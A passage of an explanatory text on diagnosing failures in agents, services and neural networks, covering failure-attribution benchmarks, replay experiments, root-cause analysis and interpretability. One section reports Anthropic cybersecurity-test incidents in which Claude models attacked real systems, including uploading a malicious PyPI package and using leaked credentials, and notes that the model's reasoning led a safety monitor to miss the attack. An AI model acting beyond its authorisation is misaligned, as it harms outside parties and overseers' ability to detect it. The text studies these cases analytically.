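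Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this on ALFAgent, one of the agent systems in the benchmark. As a side effect, inserting an error stopped the agent from recording its reasoning afterwards, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error in 99.7% of runs, regardless of what the text said. A simple classifier that scored each step using only that step's wording found the error in every run. GPT-4.1, which had no training on these labels, found it in 58.8%.

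Models that Xu and Gao trained on the ALFAgent labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points.

The word-based classifier also found 95.2% of the errors in a second system, smolagents. The two systems make up more than half of the benchmark's text traces. RecordRoute uses similar word features and also scores each step separately when it makes a prediction, so its 90.9% is weak evidence that it can work out why a run failed. On natural failures, its accuracy was much lower:

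| Benchmark and type of failure | Method | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, natural | GPT-4o, one step at a time | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, natural | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
| TraceElephant, natural | Agent searching the full trace | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, natural | The same agent, also re-running the system | 33.3% |
| AFTraj, natural (55 failures) | GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% |
| Who&When Pro, inserted | RecordRoute | 90.9% |

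These figures aren't strictly comparable. For example, the two agents that searched the TraceElephant traces also had the correct answer to the task, and the goal in AFTraj is to find the first faulty turn.

### Testing the choice by replaying the run

Zhang and colleagues' definition describes an experiment, but people and language models often predict its result without carrying it out. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that the judge in one method, AgentLocate, reasons about the corrected version from the log instead of running it. *CausalFlow* (2026) re-runs corrected solutions to programming and maths problems, but relies on a language model's prediction for web browsing.

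*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes how to run the experiment. The software repeats the recorded actions up to the suspected step, checking that every result matches the original exactly. It then substitutes a different action at that step and lets the agent continue on its own. It also runs a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action there and then continues.

The placebo is needed because agents' outputs are partly random. If the corrected version succeeds in seven runs out of ten and the placebo in only one, the correction clearly helped. But if the placebo succeeds in six, the original failure may have been mostly due to chance at a later step.

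Even a clear improvement after replacing a step doesn't prove that the step was wrong, because giving the agent the final answer would make almost any run succeed. The correction should therefore use only what the agent could have known at that point. The environment also has to be restored, which is difficult if the agent sent emails or used websites that have since changed. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies which restored runs are close enough to the originals to use.

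### Anthropic's cybersecurity test incidents

A 2026 investigation shows how much replaying can add to reading a trace. Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in which each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

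Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth case, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 found that someone at its fictional target regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered. It registered the name on PyPI, the public site where most people get Python software, and uploaded malicious code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Mythos 5 then used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

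The transcript shows that Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30, settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69, and published the package around action 1,400. It also shows what evidence the model had. At action 81, the model wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it noted that uploading malware to the real site would not be okay, and then decided that the site was probably simulated.

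The transcript doesn't establish whether Mythos 5 believed this. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew this claim in September, saying it shouldn't have relied solely on what Claude said it believed.

One reason was a comparison with fresh copies of the model. Anthropic showed the copies each tool result from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

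Anthropic also edited the transcript and had the model continue from there, much as CHIVE edits a prompt and samples new responses. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations that acknowledged it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model kept acting outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

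So whatever made Mythos 5 more willing to mention that the target might be real had little effect on what it did. This doesn't prove that its belief was insincere, because a model might continue until it is certain that a target is real. Adding a line stating that the site was live on the public internet stopped the original upload plan every time, although in 22% of continuations the model looked for a simulated site instead.

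Another model, which Anthropic used only internally, broke into an unrelated system, recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and it never did so when the company name was fictional. The name therefore seems to have mattered, but the original stop was lucky. Someone reading only the original transcript might wrongly conclude that the model reliably stops when it recognises a real target.

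For Claude Opus 4.7, the edits separated two possible triggers. This model had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and its reasoning openly described the company's website as real. Anthropic changed the evidence and measured how often the model still interacted with the site:

| Change to the transcript | Continuations that interacted with the site |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
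| Added a record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| Added a notice that the system was off limits | About 23% |
| Added an explicit prohibition from the operator | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference. Opus 4.7 had apparently been treating the attack as authorised.

These experiments have weaknesses. The model continued from a transcript that already contained its earlier behaviour, which may have encouraged more of the same. In the longer continuations, another Claude model invented the tool results, and language models graded most of the outcomes. Anthropic also could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training, though it thinks leaving out some training exercises about respecting limits probably contributed.

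### Whether stated reasoning is reliable evidence

Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiments showed that a motive a model states in its reasoning may have little effect on its choice. A model's answers to later questions can mislead in the same way, and they also depend on how the questions are worded. Opus 4.7 claimed to be authorised in 75% of its answers, but when Anthropic then asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that it had none.

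Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than replays or interpretability, because researchers have the most experience with the first two. Its own investigation gives reason to doubt that ranking. Reading the reasoning led to the claim Anthropic later withdrew, and replaying the runs showed that the internal model's decision to stop was unusual.

Reasoning can also mislead automated checks. One of Anthropic's monitors uses a language model to review transcripts for dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because repeated statements in the reasoning that everything was simulated led it to classify the attack as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcripts, leaving only the actions and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

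Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. In the internal model's case, the monitor flagged the harm only because the model had written about it, and flagged nothing when given only the actions and results. With Opus 4.7, the reasoning also helped the investigators. It suggested that the model took the company to be part of the exercise, and the edits about permission supported that explanation.

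## Finding causes in telemetry

An engineer can sometimes replay an agent's run with one step changed, but usually can't replay an outage. Instead, they have telemetry from thousands of requests, which shows what coincided with the problems. For example, the database may have been busy whenever pages were slow, or most of the failures may have come from one group of users. Such associations take little compute to find and can cut a long list of possible causes to a few. Showing that an association is causal requires either an experiment or assumptions about how the parts of the system affect each other.

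### Scoring suspects by association

Fault localisation is the search for the part of a program that makes it fail. Many tools record which parts each run used, then score each part by how closely its use coincides with failure. One popular formula is the Ochiai score:

Ochiai = f / √(F × n)

Here f is the number of failed runs that used the part, F is the total number of failed runs, and n is the total number of runs that used the part. The score is 1 if every failed run used the part and no successful run did.

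A simpler measure, the rate ratio, divides the failure rate of runs that used the part by the failure rate of runs that didn't. It also works for groups of users, settings or anything else that splits the records in two.

Suppose an online shop handles 1,000 requests and 40 fail:

| Component | Requests that used it | Failures among them | Ochiai score | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 200 | 30 | 0.34 | 12 |
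| Gift cards | 4 | 3 | 0.24 | 20 |
| Login | 1,000 | 40 | 0.20 | none |

The Ochiai score ranks payments first because 30 of the 40 failures involved them. The rate ratio ranks gift cards first because 75% of the requests that used them failed, compared with 3.7% of the rest. But only four requests used gift cards, and if one fewer of them had failed, the ratio would be about 13 instead of 20.

Both methods can miss login bugs because every request uses login, so there are no requests without it to compare against. A login bug that affects only some requests would get a low Ochiai score.

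Engineers can treat high scores as leads. According to InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026), the software company Atlassian combines correlations across its telemetry with a map of its services to produce a ranked list of hypotheses about where a failure began.

### When heavy load makes the wrong service look responsible

Heavy evening load was earlier a possible common cause of a shop's slow pages and payment errors. Numbers show how badly such a confounder can mislead. Suppose engineers record, for each of 1,000 minutes, whether load was heavy and whether the search and checkout services were slow:

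| Load | Search | Minutes | Minutes with slow checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Slow | 160 | 80 (50%) |
| Heavy | Normal | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Light | Slow | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Light | Normal | 760 | 38 (5%) |

Overall, checkout was slow in 82 of the 200 minutes when search was slow (41%) and in 58 of the other 800 (7%), a rate ratio of 5.7. But at each level of load, checkout was slow equally often whether or not search was slow. The overall difference arises because search is mostly slow at busy times, when checkout is often slow anyway. If load is the only thing connecting them, speeding up search will not speed up checkout.

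Causal inference has a notation for this difference. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in the cases where X happened to occur, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. In the shop's records, P(checkout slow | search slow) is 41%. To estimate what would happen if engineers slowed search on purpose, they can average over the levels of load, z, giving each level its ordinary share of the time:

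P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z) = 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 14%

The same sum for normal search also gives 14%, so slowing search should make no difference. The 41% was higher because 80% of the minutes with slow search were busy, compared with 20% of all minutes.

Statisticians call this calculation backdoor adjustment. It needs a record of every important common cause, so it would fail if nobody had logged the load. It also needs comparable cases. If search had been slow in every busy minute, the records couldn't show how checkout behaves when the shop is busy and search is normal. *Applications of Causality in Software Testing* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) lists both requirements among the assumptions behind the 27 studies it reviews. Engineers who can slow search at random times don't need the adjustment, because the load no longer influences when search is slow.

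Splitting the data by the wrong variable can hide a real cause. Suppose slow search makes customers reload the page, and the reloads slow down checkout. Among minutes with the same number of reloads, search and checkout times may look unrelated, even though fixing search would speed up checkout. Engineers need to know that load slows both services and that slow search delays checkout through reloads, which a table of correlations doesn't show.

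### Causal graphs and the PC algorithm

A causal graph records this kind of knowledge. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effect. The graph for the 1,000 minutes has arrows from load to search and from load to checkout. Search and checkout vary together but are conditionally independent given load, meaning that once an engineer knows the load, knowing whether search is slow doesn't help predict checkout.

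An engineer represents an intervention by deleting every arrow into the variable being set. If engineers decide when search is slow, load no longer affects it, so they delete the arrow from load to search. Nothing then connects search with checkout, which is why the estimate was 14% either way.

When nobody knows the graph, an algorithm can try to infer it from telemetry. The best known is the PC algorithm, which takes its name from its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour:

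1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Erase the line between any two variables that are statistically independent.
3. Erase the line between any remaining pair that becomes independent when one neighbouring variable stays fixed, then when two do, and so on. Note which variables separated each pair.
4. Look for chains A–B–C in which no line joins A and C. If B wasn't among the variables that separated A and C, draw arrows from both of them to B.
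5. Give each remaining line a direction if the opposite one would create a loop or another pair of arrows like those in step 4. Leave the other lines without a direction.

On the shop's records, step 3 erases the line between search and checkout because the two are independent when load is held fixed. Step 4 doesn't apply because load is what separated them, so the algorithm stops with search–load–checkout and no arrows. The data fit a graph in which load slows both services, but they fit equally well a graph in which slow search raises load, perhaps through retries, and load then slows checkout. Choosing between them requires an experiment or knowledge of the system.

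Step 4 would apply if search and checkout failed independently and either failure caused page errors. Search and checkout would then be unrelated to each other but both related to page errors, so the algorithm would draw an arrow from each to the errors.

The PC algorithm assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that a causal link always produces a statistical dependence. Engineers often build systems that break this assumption. If an online shop automatically adds servers as load rises, delays may stay constant, and load will appear to have no effect on them.

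### From a graph to a ranked list

Root-cause tools use the graph to decide which component to blame. Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, describe four common ways:

- A random walk moves from node to node along the graph's links, choosing each step at random, and ranks the nodes by how often it visits them.
- PageRank, which Google developed for ranking web pages, gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes link to it.
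- Depth-first search finds the connected groups of nodes that are behaving abnormally and blames the node at the start of each group.
- Hypothesis testing treats the failure as an intervention that changed how some component behaves, and ranks components by how much their data changed.

A tool called CIRCA combines the last approach with a causal graph. It predicts each metric from its direct causes and looks for metrics that differ from their predicted values. In the shop, slow search under heavy load would get a low score because the load explains the slowness.

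Other tools do not use a graph. NSigma computes how far a metric has moved since the failure began, relative to its normal variation. If a service normally takes 100 ms with a standard deviation of 10 ms, a reading of 160 ms has a z-score of 6. BARO does much the same but uses the median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values), which a few extreme readings barely affect.

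### Whether the graphs help

Pham, Ha and Zhang tested the graphs and the rankings separately. For the graphs, they generated data from known networks of 10 or 50 variables and ran nine discovery methods on it. They scored each result with F1, which combines the share of reported links that were real with the share of real links that were reported, and has a maximum of 1. The best score was 0.54 with 10 variables and 0.38 with 50. Ignoring the direction of the links raised the best scores to 0.76 and 0.48, so direction was a large part of the difficulty.

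Real services have many more variables. Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system with 64 services, had 212 metrics, which make 22,366 pairs. Even if no two metrics were related, testing each pair at 5% significance would find about 1,100 links in the first round.

For the rankings, the researchers ran Train Ticket and two smaller demonstration shops under simulated traffic. They overloaded processors, leaked memory, stressed disks, delayed network messages and dropped packets, so they always knew which service was at fault. They measured accuracy by averaging the share of cases in which the faulty service was ranked first, in the top two, and so on up to the top five. These are the ranges across the five faults in Train Ticket:

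| Method | Correct start time for the fault | Start time 60 seconds late |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 to 0.08 | not applicable |
| PC graph with PageRank | 0.07 to 0.15 | not tested |
| CIRCA | 0.57 to 0.93 | 0 to 0.10 |
| NSigma, no graph | 0.61 to 0.96 | 0 to 0.12 |
| BARO, no graph | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.72 to 0.99 |

Most tools that inferred a graph and then ran PageRank or a random walk on it did little better than choosing at random. CIRCA did well, but NSigma beat it on four of the five faults, so CIRCA's accuracy probably came more from comparing data from before and after the failure than from its graph. The test wasn't quite fair to CIRCA, which normally gets its graph from engineers' knowledge of which service calls which. Pham and colleagues didn't have that information, so they inferred the graph with the PC algorithm.

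The late start time ruined CIRCA's and NSigma's results, probably because the "normal" data then included a minute of faulty readings, which made large changes look ordinary. BARO uses the median and interquartile range, which are more resistant to this.

The injected faults also suited the simple methods. A program that hogs a service's processor directly raises that service's processor usage, so the largest change is a good guess at the cause. Some of the same researchers later built a broader benchmark, *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 735 failures of 11 types, five of them coding mistakes, from the same three demonstration systems, and provides 15 methods to compare.

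*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 335 failures and 68 GB of telemetry from companies' own systems (a telecom database, a bank and an online market). Each question gives a 30-minute window and asks for the faulty component, the time the fault began, the reason for it, or a combination of these.

Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran 16 methods on RCAEval, OpenRCA and a third benchmark, PetShop. They included three simple rules of their own, such as picking the metric with the largest z-score, and some basic methods that come with PetShop:

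| Benchmark and system | Best published method | Best simple rule or supplied baseline |
|---|---|---|
| RCAEval, Online Boutique | BARO, 73.6% | Threshold rule, 72.8% |
| RCAEval, Sock Shop | BARO, 84.8% | Threshold rule, 92.8% |
| RCAEval, Train Ticket | BARO, 56.0% | Largest z-score, 42.4% |
| OpenRCA, one of two market deployments | BARO, 10.6% | Largest z-score, 20.0% |
| PetShop, high traffic | Counterfactual attribution, 30.8% | Ranked correlation, 73.1% |

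Each figure is the share of cases in which the method's first choice was right, except that the OpenRCA figures include partial credit. The simple methods did better in three of these five systems and nearly tied in a fourth.

High scores also didn't carry over reliably to new data. RCAEval contains a second set of failures from Sock Shop, and BARO's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 6.7% on it. The new telemetry included disk activity, and BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in 81 of 90 cases, whatever the fault. BARO still placed the right service in its top three 95.6% of the time.

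Hu and colleagues also found silent errors in the diagnostic tools. CausalRCA called a function that a newer version of a library had removed. The program caught the error and returned the metrics in the order of the columns in its input file, which looked like a normal ranking. This happened in all 30 cases they tested with the newer version and never with the older one. A duplicated column heading caused the same fault in CIRCA on 49 of the 125 Online Boutique cases, and removing the duplicate raised CIRCA's accuracy on Online Boutique from 43.2% to 67.2%. Checking whether a ranking repeats the column order detects both faults and doesn't require knowing the right answer.

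### How language-model agents do

Since 68 GB of telemetry won't fit in a model's context window, Xu and colleagues had one model plan the investigation and another write programs to search the data. With Claude 3.5, this agent fully solved 11.34% of the OpenRCA cases.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran the same design with five models, which solved between 3.9% and 12.5% of the cases. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for mistakes in the 1,675 runs and verified its classifications. Agents misinterpreted the data in 71.2% of runs, skipped a relevant component or metric in 63.9%, and mistook a symptom for the cause in 39.9%. When the prompt warned one model about these mistakes, it acknowledged the warnings but still made the same errors, with no meaningful improvement in its results.

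Those models were well behind the best even then. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. To find out what helps, Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, gave GPT-5.2 the same precomputed list of anomalies each time and changed only its instructions. One set of instructions prescribed a five-step procedure, which included preferring the anomaly that began first. Another provided rules for telling faults apart, which a model had derived from correctly labelled failures in a different deployment of the same online market.

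| Instructions | Cases solved, out of 78 |
|---|---|
| Five-step procedure | 11 (14.1%) |
| Procedure without the preference for the earliest anomaly | 19 (24.4%) |
| Neither procedure nor rules | 22 (28.2%) |
| Procedure and rules | 28 (35.9%) |
| Rules without the procedure | 33 (42.3%) |

The gain from adding rules to the procedure remained statistically significant after Gopal and Krishnan corrected for multiple comparisons. The gains from removing the procedure were no longer significant after the correction, and Gopal and Krishnan ran most of the conditions only once, so the evidence against the procedure is weaker.

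With the preference for the earliest anomaly in place, GPT-5.2 put 53% of its start times at the very edge of the 30-minute window, compared with 15% without it. A cause does come before its effects, but Gopal and Krishnan suspect that the first readings in a window are often left over from the previous fault, so the earliest anomaly would have nothing to do with the current one.

The researchers also tried four causal discovery methods on one of the market deployments, and all four did worse than a rule that picks the largest anomalies. That rule had the right component in its top three 64.3% of the time when the researchers specified which type of metric to use, but only 14.3% of the time when they didn't. The causal discovery methods had little data, because a 30-minute window provides only about 30 readings of each metric. Also, at one reading a minute, an effect that follows its cause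 within seconds appears simultaneous with it.

Newer models have done better on a different test. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives agents 59 recorded incidents from Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. An agent scores zero on an incident if it misses any of the true causes. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of the components it named that were true causes. In May 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first at 56.2% and Step 5 Preview second at 55.6%.

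Longer investigations weren't more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Agents that kept looking tended to add symptoms to their answers. Some also lost points for naming the software the testers used to inject the fault. That software did cause the failure in one sense, but the benchmark's correct answer is the component an engineer would have to fix.

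An agent can give the correct answer without following the evidence to the cause. *OpenRCA 2.0*, a successor to the original benchmark, also labels the path from the fault to its symptoms. According to *DataTrace* (2026), a large share of the correct answers on this benchmark had no support from that path. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) likewise describes investigations in which an agent named the right component and cause with incomplete evidence. An engineer would still have to check such a diagnosis before acting on it.

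### OpenAI's goblins

The same reasoning applies to a trained model, whose telemetry includes its answers and the scores it received in training. In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The model mostly used both words in metaphors. The increase didn't seem alarming, and comparing usage before and after the launch couldn't show which of the many differences between the two models caused it.

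The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators split the traffic. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was "Nerdy". Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The rate ratio is:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

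Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. This was still only an association, because users chose the personality themselves. People who pick Nerdy may ask more often about fantasy games, which often include goblins.

But only an extreme confounder could produce a ratio that large. In the shop's records, load was heavy in 80% of the minutes with slow search and 5% of the others, a 16-fold difference, and it produced a rate ratio of 5.7. For fantasy games to explain the whole ratio of 78, they would have to come up at least 78 times as often in Nerdy conversations as elsewhere and make goblins at least 78 times as likely.

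The Nerdy prompt partly explained the playfulness, but mentions of goblins had been increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared how each reward signal had scored training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

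OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16. If the reward were equally likely to favour creatures or not in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would favour them in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Comparing outputs for the same task also removes the task as a confounder. But the reward may have favoured playful writing in general, with goblins appearing in the most playful answers. The investigators could test this with a counterfactual edit, replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescoring the answer, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a test. Even if the reward favoured only playfulness, it would have favoured the answers containing goblins, and training on them could have taught the habit.

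The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet GPT-5.4 also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked samples with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, though from different starting levels. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise alone doesn't prove this, because some other reward could have increased mentions in both. A direct test would require training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without.

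OpenAI found a way the habit could spread. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model learned to mention goblins more often. Developers then used some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which made goblins more likely even in answers without the Nerdy prompt. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also overused, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

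In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This intervention changed the prompt but not the model's weights. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate and nothing else changed, mentions across ChatGPT should have fallen by about 66%. The drop supports the view that the prompt was triggering many of the mentions, though there was no comparison group of users who kept the personality. It doesn't test whether the reward created the habit.

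GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data already contained creature words, so removing the prompt couldn't remove what the model had learned. OpenAI employees noticed the goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction there to suppress them. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, so anyone could measure the instruction's effect by running the same requests with and without it.

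For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples with creature words. This intervenes on the suspected cause itself, but OpenAI's account dates from April and covers no model after GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show whether the changes worked. Even if a later model mentions goblins no more than people do, that won't show which change mattered more, because OpenAI made both together. To find out, it would have to train models with only one of the two changes.

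## Looking inside a neural network

OpenAI traced its goblins to a reward by counting words and comparing scores. Interpretability instead works on the model's activations. It aims to give researchers what Zeller had when he fixed `sample`, which was named parts and a way to change one and see what happens. For example, a researcher might find a pattern of activations that seems to stand for "this person is male", remove it and run the network again. Unlike the names in `sample`, which a programmer chose, the pattern's meaning is something the researcher has to infer and may get wrong.

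### A translation to debug

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) discusses a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender here and the English doesn't give one, so the masculine "el" is a valid choice. A developer may still want to know whether the model chose it because the person is a doctor.

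Suppose the model uses the feminine "la" when the sentence is about a nurse. That counterfactual edit shows that the job affects the gender, but not how the network gets from one to the other. Several methods could help:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from many sentences, labelled by gender | A simple classifier that predicts the label | The activations contain the information |
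| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a huge amount of unlabelled text | A long list of candidate features, and how active each one is | A few features at a time can approximate the activations |
| Activation patching | Two runs, and an activation to copy from one to the other | The change in the output | That activation can change this output |
| Steering | A direction and a strength | New output | Pushing activations in that direction changes the behaviour |
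| Attribution graph | One prompt, and a more readable substitute for parts of the network | A diagram of which features contributed to which | How the substitute reached its output |
| Description in words | Activations, sometimes with a question | A sentence or an answer | A hypothesis worth testing |

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier applied to a model's activations, unlike a behavioural probe, which is an input to the model. For example, a researcher could train one to predict a person's gender from the activations for sentences such as "The doctor said he was late" and "The doctor said she was late". The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and predicts "male" if the total is above some threshold. If it also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about the person's gender.

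A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and both are 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The later layers read only the second one when they choose between "el" and "la". A probe that reads the first activation will always be right, but changing that activation won't affect the translation.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to label. A researcher could look for the network's parts without labels by examining neurons one at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction, meaning a pattern across many activations, and the network adds together the patterns that apply to the current input.

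A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations and h is a longer list with the strength of each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line rebuilds the activations from the features, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the W and b values to minimise this loss:

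L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, a constant λ times the sum of the feature strengths, pushes the autoencoder to use few features at once.

Suppose λ is 1, and the features' directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the "doctor" feature has a strength of 3, leaving it out adds 9 to the error, while including it in full adds 3 to the penalty. For a weaker feature, with a strength of 0.5, leaving it out adds 0.25 to the error, while including it in full adds 0.5 to the penalty, so the autoencoder leaves it out. A feature that matters to a bug may therefore be missing from the list. Some newer designs drop the penalty and allow a fixed number of active features instead.

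Researchers name a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active, or they ask a language model to do this. The training loss does not require a feature to have a meaning that people would recognise.

### Activation patching

To test whether the network uses some information, a researcher can run it on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. In the translation example, the clean run uses the sentence about the doctor and the corrupted run uses the one about the nurse. The researcher repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied from the clean run, then checks whether the network now produces "el".

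Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, measure the share of the clean behaviour that a patch restores:

share restored = 1 − D(patched) / D(corrupted)

D measures how far a run's output probabilities are from the clean run's. For each token, it multiplies the clean probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the clean probability to the other run's probability, then adds up the results. A share of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative share means the patch moved the output probabilities further from the clean run's.

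Suppose the probability of "el" is 90% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 70% after the patch, and "la" accounts for the rest. D is about 1.76 for the corrupted run and 0.12 for the patched one, so the patch restores 93%. It restores 75% when measured by the probability of "el" alone. Researchers therefore need to choose the measure before they see the results.

Cirillo and colleagues patched a network that classifies sounds. They copied the output of one early module from a run on a vacuum cleaner into a run on rain. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed to "vacuum cleaner". But patching any one of the first three such modules was enough, so the result doesn't identify a single place where the network recognises vacuum cleaners. Ablating an activation can instead understate its role, because another part of the network may do the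 same job.

Aswal and colleagues used both tests on models that reason in activations instead of written text. Earlier researchers had found patterns in these hidden "thoughts" that looked like a search through possible paths. Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in a control model that lacked the feedback loop supposed to produce them. They then removed the thoughts from a model called Coconut:

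| Task | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Following links in a graph | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Arithmetic | 35.7% | 7.7% |

On the graph task, patching the thoughts also restored none of the clean behaviour. The thoughts contained readable information about the graph, but the model's answers didn't depend on it. In arithmetic, the answers did depend on the thoughts. These were small models built on GPT-2, but the results show that the same kind of activation can affect answers in one task and not in another.

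Patching every feature separately requires one run of the network per feature. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when that activation changes slightly. The estimate can be badly wrong when the effect of a large change isn't proportional to that of a small one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, found that the estimates tended to run opposite to the measured effects near the end of training. Researchers can use the estimates to choose which features to patch, but they still have to patch those features to measure the effects.

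### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

In this formula, h is the network's own activations, d is the direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the activations the opposite way. If adding a "male person" direction to the nurse sentence changes "la" to "el", the direction can influence the article's gender.

Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction will disrupt it, so researchers limit the strength and compare the result with the effect of steering in random directions. Steering can also produce a behaviour through a direction that the model rarely uses on its own.

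### Attribution graphs and descriptions in words

Patching and steering usually test one possible cause at a time, while an attribution graph is meant to show a whole chain of steps. Researchers first train a substitute for parts of the network, built from features like those of a sparse autoencoder. They run it on one prompt, calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, and remove the weakest links. For the doctor sentence, the graph might show a "doctor" feature activating a "masculine noun" feature, which makes "el" more likely.

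The substitute imitates the original imperfectly, so the graph is a hypothesis about the original network. To test it, researchers can suppress the "masculine noun" feature in the original and see whether the preference for "el" falls. Each graph also covers only one prompt.

Two newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What gender is this person?" A natural-language autoencoder combines a model that describes an activation in words with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

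Both can produce a plausible answer for the wrong reason. An oracle that detects "doctor" in the activations might output "male" because of its own associations. The autoencoder's description might contain a false detail that barely worsens the reconstruction. Even a correct description shows only that the information is present, so it needs the same follow-up by patching or steering. Developers have begun to use these autoencoders on behaviours that nobody planted.

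### OpenAI's persona features

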